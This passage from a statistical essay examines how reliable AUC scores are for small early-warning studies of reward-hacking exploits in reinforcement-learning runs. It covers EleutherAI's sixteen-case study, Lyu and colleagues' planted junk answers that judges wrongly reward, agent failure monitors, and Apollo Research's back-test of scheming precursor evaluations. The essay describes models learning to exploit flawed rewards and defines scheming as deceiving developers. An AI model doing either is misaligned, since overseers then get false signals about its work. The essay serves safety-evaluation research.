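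Logit intervals did better than symmetric ones for high AUCs. Kottas and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of several combinations of AUC and sample size. With 20 positives, 20 negatives and a true AUC of 0.9, two common symmetric intervals contained the true value 88% and 89% of the time, while the logit interval contained it slightly more often than its 95% target. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, combined the logit scale with DeLong's standard error and got coverage close to 95% with as few as 56 cases. The logit interval is therefore the safer choice for sixteen cases, though neither study tested a sample of that size.

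Cho and colleagues identify another reason that intervals based on Hanley and McNeil's formula are too narrow. When we estimate the quantities in the formula from the data, dividing by mn makes the variance too small on average, and dividing by (m − 1)(n − 1) corrects this. With thousands of cases the difference is negligible. With six cases in one group and ten in the other, the divisor falls from 60 to 45 and the standard error rises from 0.093 to 0.107.

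### When the score is perfect

Most of these methods break down at an AUC of 1.00. Every positive scores above every negative, so all the shares in DeLong's method equal 1 and both variances are zero. Every bootstrap resample also has an AUC of 1. Both methods therefore give an interval from 1 to 1, as if there were no uncertainty. The logit interval does not exist, because the log odds of 1 are infinite. With a small correction, Kottas and colleagues' modified interval can still be computed, but for sixteen cases its lower limit is 0.97, which is far too high.

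Perfect AUCs are not unusual in small samples. If a predictor's true AUC is 0.90 and its scores for positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, it will get a perfect AUC on six positives and ten negatives about 12% of the time. Under the exponential model, the figure is 18%. EleutherAI's later result of 1.00 is therefore compatible with no improvement on its earlier 0.90.

Cho and colleagues refer to an exact method that Obuchowski and Lieber introduced in 2002 for AUCs close to 1. The logic of such a bound is to look for the lowest true AUC that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time. Anything lower would make the observed result too surprising. For six positives and ten negatives, the calculation gives:

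| Assumption about the scores | 95% lower bound on the true AUC |
|---|---|
| Two bell curves of equal width | 0.85 |
| Two exponential distributions | 0.82 |
| None | 0.61 |

To check the exponential figure, let r be A/(1 − A), the odds that a random positive scores above a random negative. The chance that all ten negatives score below all six positives is the product of kr/(kr + 6) for k from 1 to 10. This equals 5% when A is 0.82.

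The last row needs even less. Pairing each of the six positives with a different negative, and leaving out the other four negatives, gives six pairs with no case in common. Each pair is in the right order with probability A, so all six are with probability A⁶. A perfect score also requires the other 54 pairs to be in order, so its probability is at most A⁶. Setting A⁶ to 0.05 gives A = 0.61. This bound depends only on the size of the smaller class, so adding a thousand negatives would leave it at 0.61.

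A permutation test instead gives the probability of a perfect AUC if the predictor's scores were unrelated to the outcome. Any six of the sixteen cases would then be equally likely to be the positives. There are 8,008 possible sets of six, and only one fills the top six places, so the probability of a perfect AUC by chance is 1 in 8,008, or about 0.01%. With five positives and five negatives, it is 1 in 252. With three of each, it is 1 in 20, so even a perfect AUC is weak evidence.

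The perfect score of EleutherAI's best method is thus strong evidence against pure chance, provided the cases are independent. It doesn't show that the method's true AUC is close to 1, since a method with a true AUC of 0.85 would also get a perfect score in about one in twenty studies.

### How far chance can move the AUC

The same reasoning applies to imperfect scores. If scores have nothing to do with outcomes, the AUC averages 0.5, and its standard deviation is

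√((m + n + 1)/(12mn)),

a formula that also appears in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018). For six positives and ten negatives it gives √(17/720), or 0.154. By luck alone, a worthless predictor will often score anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65.

EleutherAI's early AUC of 0.63 for importance sampling with an unrelated model is 0.9 standard deviations above 0.5. Of the 8,008 possible arrangements, 43% are at least that far from 0.5 in either direction. The prompted model's 0.27 is 1.5 standard deviations below 0.5, and 15% of arrangements are at least that extreme. That method's backwards ranking of the cases may be due to chance, so it doesn't need another explanation.

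An AUC on sixteen cases split this way must reach 0.82 (49 of 60 pairs) for fewer than 5% of arrangements to be at least as far from 0.5. An AUC of 0.75 would not pass, though it might look respectable in a larger study.

The usual Mann-Whitney test has a weakness, however, because it checks whether the two classes have identical score distributions. Grendar (2025), in *wmwAUC*, points out that this is a narrower condition than an AUC of 0.5. Dowd and colleagues make the same distinction and note that two different distributions can have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Suppose each positive independently has an equal chance of scoring above all the negatives or below all of them, as could happen if some exploits rise early and others remain unusually flat until late in training. The true AUC is 0.5, but the chance that all six positives land at the top is 1 in 2⁶, or 1 in 64. The chance calculated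 by the permutation test would be 1 in 8,008.

*Permutation-based inference for the AUC* (2016) develops a test that allows for this. For each rearrangement, it divides the AUC's distance from 0.5 by a standard error estimated from that rearrangement, instead of using the distance alone. With large samples, this corrects for unequal spread, and inverting the test gives a confidence interval. In simulations, *Inference for the Mann-Whitney Effect for Right-Censored and Tied Data* (2016) found such permutation intervals very accurate even in small samples, while some bootstrap intervals contained the true value slightly less often than they should. But when the AUC is perfect, the estimated standard error is zero, so the test can't be computed.

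### Comparing two predictors on the same cases

If two predictors score the same cases, we should not compare their separate confidence intervals. Some cases are hard for both predictors, and mistakes that they share cancel out when we subtract one AUC from the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the two estimated AUCs. Suppose two predictors have true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90, with six positives and ten negatives. Tested on separate sets of cases, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.155. Tested on the same cases with a correlation of 0.8, it has a standard error of 0.075. Even this is not enough to establish a difference of 0.10, but it is half the uncertainty for half the number of cases.

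DeLong's method estimates the correlation from the data. For each case, we subtract its share under one predictor from its share under the other, then apply the variance formula to the sixteen differences. Suppose predictor A ranks one negative above every positive, for an AUC of 0.90, and predictor B ranks two negatives above every positive, for an AUC of 0.80. If A's misplaced negative is also one of B's two, the predictors disagree about only one negative, and the standard error of the difference is 0.10. If A's misplaced negative is not one of B's two, the standard error is 0.18. The two AUCs are the same in both situations, so readers cannot run a paired test from the published AUCs alone.

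A paired permutation test compares two predictors' AUCs without a variance formula. We convert each predictor's scores to ranks to put them on the same scale. For each case, we flip a coin to decide whether to swap the two predictors' ranks. After doing this for every case, we recalculate the difference in AUC. With sixteen cases, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible patterns of swaps. If the observed difference is larger than nearly all the differences from these patterns, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

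EleutherAI did not publish the ranking of each case, so an outsider cannot run either test. At the early cutoff, the two importance-sampling methods with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.63 differed by 16 pairs out of 60. If their AUCs were uncorrelated, this difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is inconclusive. If the correlation were 0.5, it would be 2.0 standard errors, just enough for the conventional 5% threshold. At the later cutoff, one method had a perfect AUC, so DeLong's formula would give that AUC zero variance and overstate the evidence for a difference.

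Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. Shu and Zou calculated the sample size for comparing two ways to diagnose a heart condition, with expected AUCs of 0.80 and 0.92. They wanted an 80% chance that the lower confidence limit for the difference would be above 0.05. They needed 127 patients with a correlation of 0.8 and 434 with no correlation. Hanley and McNeil calculated that two predictors with true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, tested on separate sets, would each need 176 positives and 176 negatives for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

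### How many cases are enough

The Hanley-McNeil formula gives these standard errors:

| Positives + negatives | True AUC 0.7 | True AUC 0.8 | True AUC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| 6 + 10 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.093 |
| 20 + 20 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.051 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.032 |

A rough margin of error is twice the standard error. With five cases of each outcome, an estimated AUC of 0.8 has a margin of about 0.3, so the predictor could be anything from useless to excellent. With 20 of each, a predictor with a true AUC of 0.7 would typically score more than two standard errors above 0.5, so we could usually tell that it works, but not how well. With 50 of each, the margin for an AUC of 0.8 is still 0.09. Halving the margin takes about four times as many cases.

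A more useful way to plan is to decide which lower limit would justify using the predictor. Shu and Zou's formula gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance that the lower end of the 95% interval will be above a chosen value. If the true AUC is 0.9, the classes are the same size and their scores are equally spread out, the formula gives:

| Lower limit should be above | Positives + negatives |
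|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 + 10 |
| 0.70 | 25 + 25 |
| 0.85 | 206 + 206 |

Shu and Zou simulated the last row, and the lower limit was above 0.85 in 83% of their samples. The sample sizes in the first two rows come from the same formula but are smaller than those of the one-predictor studies they tested, so a careful researcher would add some cases. The last row has 412 cases, more than the 325 runs that Deng and colleagues assembled for their simulator. A small team can therefore realistically show that a predictor is better than chance, but usually not that it is excellent.

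These totals assume equal classes, and extra cases help much less if they all belong to the larger class. Starting from six positives and ten negatives with a true AUC of 0.9, we can compare three ways to expand the study:

| Positives + negatives | Standard error, exponential model | Standard error, equal bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 10 | 0.093 | 0.082 |
| 6 + 100 | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| 6 + 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.061 |
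| 12 + 10 | 0.069 | 0.067 |

Under the exponential model, adding six positives reduces the standard error more than adding 990 negatives. Under the bell-curve model, the two reductions are nearly equal. With only the original six positives, going from 100 negatives to 1,000 barely reduces the standard error in either model, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the scores those six happened to receive. Runs without an exploit are the easiest to collect, but once a study has several times as many negatives as positives, its budget is better spent on runs likely to produce the exploit.

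## Which cases count, and when do sixteen cases carry less information than sixteen?

Extra cases make an AUC more precise only if their labels are right and each one adds information. A case can end up in the wrong class because of how researchers define emergence, how few answers they use to estimate it, or when they stop the run. Cases from the same model also tend to resemble each other, so sixteen of them can carry far less information than sixteen independent cases.

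### How far a few labels can move the AUC

Changing the threshold, say from EleutherAI's 10% of answers to Deng and colleagues' half, can turn positives into negatives. The predictor's scores stay the same, but its AUC may change. Suppose six positives all score above ten negatives, and we then change one or two labels:

| Change | Positives + negatives | Pairs in order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 10 | 60 of 60 | 1.00 |
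| Lowest-scoring positive becomes a negative | 5 + 11 | 55 of 55 | 1.00 |
| Highest-scoring positive becomes a negative | 5 + 11 | 50 of 55 | 0.91 |
| Lowest-scoring negative becomes a positive | 7 + 9 | 54 of 63 | 0.86 |
| Highest-scoring positive and lowest-scoring negative trade labels | 6 + 10 | 45 of 60 | 0.75 |

Relabelling the lowest-scoring positive leaves a perfect AUC unchanged because its score lies on the boundary between the classes. Errors far from the boundary lower the AUC much more, and two of them reduce it from 1.00 to 0.75, which is too low to rule out chance with this split. Relabelling can also raise the AUC. If one negative scores above all six positives, the AUC is 0.90, but counting that case as a positive raises it to 1.00.

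When labelling errors are unrelated to the scores, they pull the AUC towards 0.5. A pair with one wrong label is then a coin flip, and a pair with two wrong labels is in reverse. If a share a of the labelled positives are really negatives, and a share b of the labelled negatives are really positives, then on average

observed AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

With one wrong label among six positives and one among ten negatives, a perfect predictor would have an average AUC of 0.87.

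Researchers can repeat the scoring at several thresholds to see whether the result depends on the choice. Lyu and colleagues varied theirs from a rise of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 10, and required it at either one test or two in a row. The number of positives ranged from 9 to 12, but the AUC of their exposure score stayed between 0.974 and 0.983. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses twelve pairs of thresholds to date emergence. One threshold in each pair applies to the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, and the other to the model's use of the shortcut. The paper takes the most common of the twelve dates as the onset, and the earliest and latest as an interval around it.

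### Labels from small samples

Even with a fixed threshold, researchers have to estimate whether a case passed it. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut off language models' reasoning about mathematics problems at various points and had the models continue from each point four times. A point counted as a breakthrough if at least three of the four attempts succeeded and the success rate stayed as high at the next point. A model with a true success rate of 50% has a 31% chance of succeeding at least three times out of four, so Bulut added four attempts in doubtful cases. Requiring at least six successes out of eight reduces that chance to 14%.

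More sampling does not settle every case. Bulut took 148 cases in which a model had succeeded in one, two or three of four attempts and extended each to eight attempts. Of these, 55 had at most two successes, 38 had at least six, and the other 55 had three to five. In those last 55 cases, the model probably solves the problem about half the time, so neither label describes the case well.

EleutherAI's labels may have a similar weakness. At the last three checkpoints it measured, the team took only three ordinary answers per problem. Four of its exploit types had 62 problems between them, or about 46 answers per type at each of these checkpoints. If an exploit's true rate were 7%, five or more of the 46 answers would be exploits 22% of the time, which would put the observed rate above 10%. Because EleutherAI counted a case as positive if the rate passed 10% at any point, three such checkpoints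 would give that exploit a 52% chance of a wrong label. Most of the positives were probably well above the threshold, since the rate over all types reached 61%. The labels of the two types that stayed below 10% are less certain, and the result depends heavily on them.

If a single high reading is enough to count as a rise, a run with thirty tests has thirty chances for error. Lyu and colleagues reduced this risk by using 200 answers per test and requiring a rise at two tests in a row.

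### Runs that ended too early

In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a lone opening bracket became an exploit at step 40 and the phrase "Thought process:" became one at step 170. If the run had ended at step 150, the phrase would have counted as a negative.

Some of their actual negatives may be of this kind. They fitted a curve that relates the step of the first exploit to its exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step:

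ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure).

At an exposure of 0.5, the predicted onset is around step 575, but the runs lasted 300 steps. That prediction is an extrapolation, since no exploit in the main runs emerged with an exposure below 1.92. If it holds, longer runs would turn some low-scoring negatives into positives, and the AUC could fall. The published AUC therefore applies to exploits that emerge within 300 steps.

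An exploit can also be a negative because another exploit took over the run. Once one exploit fills most of the model's answers, the others have little opportunity to earn rewards. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems, ten kinds of junk had an exposure above 1.92 and did not emerge, and nine of them were in runs where a kind with higher exposure took over. Those nine might well have been positives in runs without that competition. In their timing analysis, Lyu and colleagues therefore treated each kind of junk as censored from the moment another one emerged, but they still counted it as a negative when they computed the AUC.

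### Easy negatives

Leaving out the doubtful cases would avoid many labelling errors, but it would also make the test easier. Medical researchers call the resulting error spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks better than it is when the study includes very ill and very healthy people but few in between. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* gives an example from a study of coronavirus antibodies, in which removing the 241 people with intermediate readings leaves 615 clear-cut cases.

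It often arises when researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says the patients are then typically "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". The article cites a review of 184 studies, in which this design overstated performance threefold compared with recruiting everyone from one group. The review measured performance as the odds of an alarm among the ill divided by the odds among the healthy. A test with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 is like raising the hit rate to 87% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 13%.

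The controls may also be people whom no doctor suspected of having the disease. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* warns that such people belong to a different clinical population from the one in which doctors will use the test. Similarly, a developer has little reason to expect exploits from a control model trained only on ordinary data. Developers need a warning system for models training on tasks with loopholes, where it is hard to predict which loopholes a model will learn.

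The size of the bias varies, so we cannot correct for easy negatives by subtracting a standard amount. In *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, the combined AUC of a blood marker was 0.90 in six trials that included healthy people among the controls and 0.85 in four that did not, although nobody tested the difference for significance. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, the AUC was 0.96 with healthy controls and 0.97 with controls who had other diseases. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* recommends treating high AUCs from comparisons with easy negatives as development estimates until someone tests the marker on the people it is meant for.

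Adding easy negatives can raise a predictor's AUC even when the predictor hasn't improved. Suppose a predictor always ranks easy negatives below the positives but guesses on hard ones. With eight easy negatives and two hard ones, its AUC is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/10, or 0.90. With 98 easy negatives and two hard ones, it is 0.99.

### Sixteen cases from two models

EleutherAI's study has the same mix. Eight of its ten negatives come from the control model, and the other two come from the exploit-trained model, as do all six positives. A predictor could use only the model's identity, giving every case from the exploit-trained model the same high score and every control case a lower one. It would correctly order all 48 positive-negative pairs that compare the two models and tie on the 12 pairs within the exploit-trained model. Each tie counts as half, so its AUC would be (48 + 6)/60, or 0.90.

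EleutherAI's best method also had an AUC of 0.90 at the early cutoff, but it may have done more than tell the models apart. Its 54 correctly ranked pairs could be 48 between models and 6 within the exploit-trained model, or 42 between models and all 12 within it. The AUC within that model could therefore be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00, and calculating it would require the ranking of individual cases.

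The perfect AUC at the later cutoff is more informative, because the method ordered all 12 pairs within the model correctly. If it had ranked that model's eight exploit types at random, the two negatives would have had a 1 in 28 (3.6%) chance of taking the bottom two places. This is some evidence that the method can tell exploit types apart, but it is much weaker than the evidence from sixteen independent cases, where the chance would be 1 in 8,008. Under the exponential model from the calculations for perfect scores, the 95% lower bound on the true AUC drops from 0.82 to 0.55.

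The cases also form groups by exploit type, since the same eight types appear in both models. A predictor based only on which six types are easy to learn would give a high score to all six positives and to the same six types in the control model, and a low score to the other four negatives. Each positive would score higher than four negatives and tie with six, for an AUC of 0.70. Ranking exploit types correctly within one model helps decide which loopholes to patch, but it does not show that the method could distinguish a run that will learn an exploit from another run of the same recipe that will not.

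EleutherAI's post is inconsistent about where the ten negatives came from. Two came from the exploit-trained model according to some passages, while according to others that model learned every exploit type and all ten came from controls. If all ten came from controls, all 60 pairs compare cases from different models. A predictor that used only which model each case came from would then have an AUC of 1.00, and there would be no within-model pairs to test anything else. The version with two negatives from the exploit-trained model is more likely, because eight exploit types in each of two models make sixteen cases and the post's discussion relies on those two negatives.

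### Pooled and within-group AUCs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with far more data in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Other researchers had trained monitors to predict whether an agent's run would fail and reported AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94, usually after pooling many different tasks.

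To find out what those AUCs measure, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used collections in which the same model attempted the same task several times. They divided the pairs of failed and successful runs into those that share a model and task and those that do not:

pooled AUC = w × within-group AUC + (1 − w) × between-group AUC,

where w is the share of pairs within a group. In EleutherAI's study, w is 12/60, or 0.2. In the agent collections it was below 0.001, so the pooled AUC depended almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks or models.

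In their example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate, without looking at the run itself, has an AUC of 0.90 when the runs from both tasks are pooled. Within each task, all ten runs get the same score, so the AUC is exactly 0.50.

One collection contained 6,834 runs by 17 models on 134 tasks. Monitors that used the first few steps of each run had pooled AUCs of 0.73 to 0.75, but within-group AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.54. A predictor that used only the task's subject area and official difficulty level reached a pooled AUC of 0.826 before the run began. Difficulty alone was very informative, since the agents failed 31% of the time on the easiest tasks and 96% on the hardest.

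Wrong labels can also pull a within-group AUC towards 0.5, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues deliberately corrupted some labels to measure the effect. The mislabelling they had observed was too rare to explain the gap. They also found that some information about individual runs appears as the runs proceed. Among runs of at least ten turns in another collection, the within-group AUC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. In replays with one of the models, however, stopping runs early helped only when the within-group AUC was about 0.84 to 0.93.

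Bulut found a similar gap when reconstructing a published method that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be right. After only four tokens of reasoning, the pooled AUC was 0.849 and the AUC within individual problems was 0.496. When a study has one attempt per problem, w is zero, and even a very high pooled AUC cannot show that the method detects anything about the attempt. Bulut recommends comparing such methods with a baseline that uses only the question. For early warnings, the equivalent baseline would use only the recipe or the model's name.

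A high pooled AUC can still be useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, within a fixed budget, choosing tasks by expected difficulty solved up to 3.5 times as many as taking them in turn. Similarly, a developer choosing between recipes wants to know which is riskier, so comparisons between recipes are the right test. Once the developer has chosen a recipe and is watching ten runs of it, they need comparisons between runs of that recipe.

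The pooled AUC can also be too low. Suppose one model's negatives score 1 and 2 and its positives 3 and 4, while another model's negatives score 11 and 12 and its positives 13 and 14. The order within each model is perfect, but the pooled AUC is 12/16, or 0.75, because the first model's positives score below the second model's negatives. Michael and Tian, in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, show that either the pooled or the within-group AUC can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0.5, and that the appropriate choice depends on what causes the differences between groups.

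Within-group AUCs can be averaged in several ways. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each group by its number of pairs, and Michael and Tian weight all groups equally. The centre-adjusted AUC in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019), designed for trials at several hospitals, weights each group by its number of positives. The choice matters when groups are small. If one model has six positives, two negatives and an AUC of 0.5, and another has one positive, three negatives and an AUC of 1, the average is 0.60 when weighted by pairs, 0.75 when weighted equally and 0.57 when weighted by positives.

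### A study with more runs

Lyu and colleagues designed their experiment so that predicting the outcome would require more than knowing the judge. They planted 14 kinds of junk answers in the starting model at three doses and rotated the doses across three seeds, so that every kind received every dose once. The judge accepts each kind at the same rate whatever the seed, so the acceptance rate alone gives the same ranking for all three seeds. But exposure, the rate at which the model produces each kind, differs between seeds.

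Of the 36 main runs, 24 were core runs, which covered every combination of four judges, two difficulty levels (hard and easy problems) and three seeds. Nine more runs used three other judges, and the other three had no planted junk. The researchers recorded every exposure score before the corresponding run began.

With 14 kinds of junk in each of 24 core runs, there were 336 cases, of which 9 were positive. The results were:

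| Score | AUC, core runs | Average AUC within runs with an exploit | First exploit ranked top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 0.990 | 12 of 12 runs |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 0.937 | 0.954 | 6 of 12 |
| Model's starting rate | 0.847 | 0.837 | 2 of 12 |

The last two columns cover the 12 main runs in which an exploit emerged, including five with the additional judges. Unlike the agent monitors, exposure did as well within runs as across them.

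Exposure's lead of 0.037 over the acceptance rate looks small, partly because many negatives were easy for both scores. One judge accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems, and its six core runs supplied 84 of the 327 negatives. The difference would be larger for a developer who had time to patch only one loophole, since exposure picked the right one in all 12 runs and the acceptance rate did so in six.

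To estimate uncertainty, Lyu and colleagues resampled whole runs within each judge, which kept all 14 kinds of junk from a run together. The 95% interval for the lead was 0.020 to 0.055. This resampling does not account for all the dependence in the data, because the 12 runs with an exploit started from only three checkpoints, one per seed. Runs from the same checkpoint produce each kind of junk at the same initial rate.

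The researchers therefore also counted by checkpoint. A score was right for a checkpoint only if it ranked the first exploit highest in every run from that checkpoint where an exploit emerged. Exposure was right for all three main checkpoints, and the other two scores were right for none. But with only three checkpoints, equally good scores would still produce a 3 to 0 result, in one direction or the other, 25% of the time.

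Six further runs, each from its own checkpoint, provided more independent evidence. These had only two kinds of planted junk, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler scores. The combined results depend on what counts as a unit:

| Exposure compared with | By run | Chance if equally good | By checkpoint | Chance if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 10 to 0 | 0.2% | 7 to 0 | 1.6% |
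| Starting rate | 12 to 0 | 0.05% | 5 to 0 | 6.3% |

The table omits runs and checkpoints for which both scores were right. When cases are counted by checkpoint, the lead over the acceptance rate still meets the conventional 5% threshold, but the lead over the starting rate just misses it. Counting by checkpoint is probably too strict, since runs from the same checkpoint often had different judges, so the strength of the evidence is somewhere between what counting by run and counting by checkpoint would give. The six extra runs do not measure how often the scores disagree in ordinary training, because the researchers picked pairs on which the scores disagreed.

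Lyu and colleagues left out another four runs that repeated a main run with one kind of junk blocked. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four. In two of them, the first exploit was the same as in the original run, so including them would have counted one outcome twice.

### Standard errors for clustered cases

For averages such as an exploit rate, statisticians describe the loss of information by the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines it as the variance with clustered sampling divided by the variance with simple random sampling. It equals

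1 + (cases per cluster − 1) × correlation within a cluster,

and dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size. For sixteen cases from two models, with eight in each, the formula gives:

| Correlation within a model | Design effect | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2 |

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* attributes the loss of information to influences that members of a farm, household or village share. Cases from one model similarly share its weights, training data and seed. The effect on an AUC is more complicated because an influence that raises all of a model's scores equally cancels out when we compare two cases from that model.

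Obuchowski's 1997 method, an extension of DeLong's, allows for both effects. Before calculating the variance, Obuchowski adds up DeLong's shares (of negatives below each positive, and of positives above each negative) within each cluster. For cluster i, with mᵢ positives and nᵢ negatives, let Xᵢ be the sum of the positives' shares and Yᵢ the sum of the negatives' shares. If A is the AUC, the cluster's deviations from the average are

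uᵢ = Xᵢ − mᵢA and vᵢ = Yᵢ − nᵢA.

Following the code in *R/doAUCcluster.R*, the variance is then

K₁/(K₁ − 1) × Σuᵢ²/m² + K₀/(K₀ − 1) × Σvᵢ²/n² + 2K/(K − 1) × Σuᵢvᵢ/(mn),

where m and n are the total numbers of positives and negatives, K is the number of clusters, K₁ the number that contain positives and K₀ the number that contain negatives. With one case per cluster, this is DeLong's formula.

Suppose six positives come from three models and ten negatives come from five other models, with two cases per model. Both negatives from one model score above both positives from another, and the other 56 positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so A is 0.933. In the model with the low positives, each positive scores above eight of the ten negatives, so X is 1.6 and u is 1.6 − 1.867, or −0.267. In the other two models with positives, u is 0.133. The squares of the three u values add up to 0.107,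 so the first term is (3/2) × 0.107/36, or 0.0044. The same steps give 0.0044 for the negatives, and the last term is zero because no model has cases of both kinds. The standard error is √0.0089, or 0.094. DeLong's method, which treats the sixteen cases as independent, gives 0.061.

Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* applies Obuchowski's method to a reader's ratings of 65 arteries from 36 patients. The AUC is 0.984 with a standard error of 0.011, and the symmetric 95% interval runs from 0.963 to 1.005. Clustered standard errors, like ordinary ones, can therefore produce an interval that extends above 1, the maximum possible AUC. Calculating the interval in log odds gives 0.942 to 0.996.

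The method fails on EleutherAI's study because all six positives come from one model. K₁ is then 1, so the first term divides by zero. With only one exploit-trained model, we can't estimate how much results vary between such models.

The bootstrap can also account for clusters by resampling them whole. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) describes a version that draws patients, keeps all of each patient's images, and uses the same draws for both predictors when comparing two. For early warnings, we would draw whole models or starting checkpoints. This needs a reasonable number of them, since three checkpoints give only ten distinct resamples. With EleutherAI's two models, a quarter of resamples would contain the control model twice and therefore no positives.

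A permutation test can avoid comparisons between models by shuffling the outcomes only within each model. If group i has mᵢ positives and nᵢ negatives, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the standard deviation of a worthless predictor's within-group AUC as

√(Σ mᵢnᵢ(mᵢ + nᵢ + 1)/12) / Σ mᵢnᵢ.

For six positives and two negatives in one model, this is 0.25, so a worthless predictor would often score between 0.25 and 0.75. Ten independently trained models with the same split would reduce it to 0.08. Adding 72 more control cases to EleutherAI's study would give it almost as many negatives as the 80 cases in those ten models, but the figure would stay at 0.25.

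## How much does choosing a predictor or threshold after the fact raise its score?

With six positives and ten negatives, a researcher who tries eight useless predictors and reports only the best will get an AUC of about 0.72 on average. If the researcher can also choose the direction of each score and the checkpoint at which to stop measuring, the average can exceed 0.8. Even an honest researcher can introduce this selection bias by looking at the outcomes before settling on a method.

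### The best of eight useless predictors

The AUC of a useless predictor averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.154 for this split. The highest of eight independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of eight averages

0.5 + 1.42 × 0.154 = 0.72.

Counting all 8,008 possible arrangements gives the same figure without assuming a bell curve. The AUC is at least 0.82 in 168 of them (2.1%), so the chance that at least one of eight predictors reaches 0.82 is 1 − (1 − 0.021)⁸, or 16%.

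Researchers often have other choices too. They can decide afterwards that a low score is the warning sign, which turns any AUC below 0.5 into one above it. They can also compute each score at two cutoffs, an early checkpoint and a later one, and keep the better result. The same exact count gives:

| Choices made after seeing the outcomes | Average AUC reported | Chance of 0.82 or more |
|---|---|---|
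| None, one predictor | 0.50 | 2% |
| Best of eight predictors | 0.72 | 16% |
| Best of eight, either direction | 0.77 | 29% |
| Best of eight, two cutoffs | 0.77 | 29% |
| Best of eight, two cutoffs, either direction | 0.81 | 50% |

The rows with two cutoffs are calculated as if a predictor's two AUCs were unrelated. The two AUCs share data and tend to agree, so the real gain from a second cutoff is smaller than those rows show. Similarly, picking the best of eight variants of one idea gains less from luck than picking the best of eight different ideas.

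Researchers can also choose the threshold that defines emergence. If one of the sixteen cases is close enough to that threshold to count either way, picking the more favourable label raises a useless predictor's average AUC from 0.50 to about 0.53. The alarm threshold does not affect the AUC, but it affects any score based on alarms. If a researcher picks the alarm threshold that maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, a useless predictor will average a difference of 27 percentage points on these sixteen cases and zero on new ones.

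Selection also inflates the scores of good predictors. If eight independent predictors all have a true AUC of 0.70, the highest-scoring one will average a little over 0.85 on sixteen cases. Its score will probably fall back towards 0.70 on the next sixteen.

Readers can allow for selection if researchers report everything they tried. With eight independent predictors, the best must reach an AUC of 0.92 (55 of 60 pairs), rather than the 0.82 required of a single predictor, to keep the risk of a chance result in either direction below 5%. EleutherAI published eight AUCs, from four methods at two cutoffs, and the best was 1.00. A random ranking has a 1 in 8,008 chance of a perfect score, which rises to about 0.1% over eight independent tries, so selection among these eight cannot explain the result if the sixteen cases are independent. The evidence within the exploit-trained model is weaker,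 because a random ranking has a 1 in 28 chance of putting that model's two negatives at the bottom, which rises to 25% over eight independent tries.

The best of several correlations is likely to be too high, for the same reason as the best of several AUCs. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built several short tests of skills such as persistence and adaptability, and compared AI agents' results with the same agents' scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. One adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three others were above 0.8. Brown and colleagues report large error bars on their predictions.

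### Apollo Research's back-test

A back-test applies a prediction method to outcomes that are already known. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, describes one in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). A model is scheming when it deceives or works against its developers or users to pursue a conflicting goal. In May 2024, Apollo built precursor evaluations, which tested two abilities it considered necessary for scheming, and hoped they would give early warning. In December 2024, it published evaluations of scheming itself.

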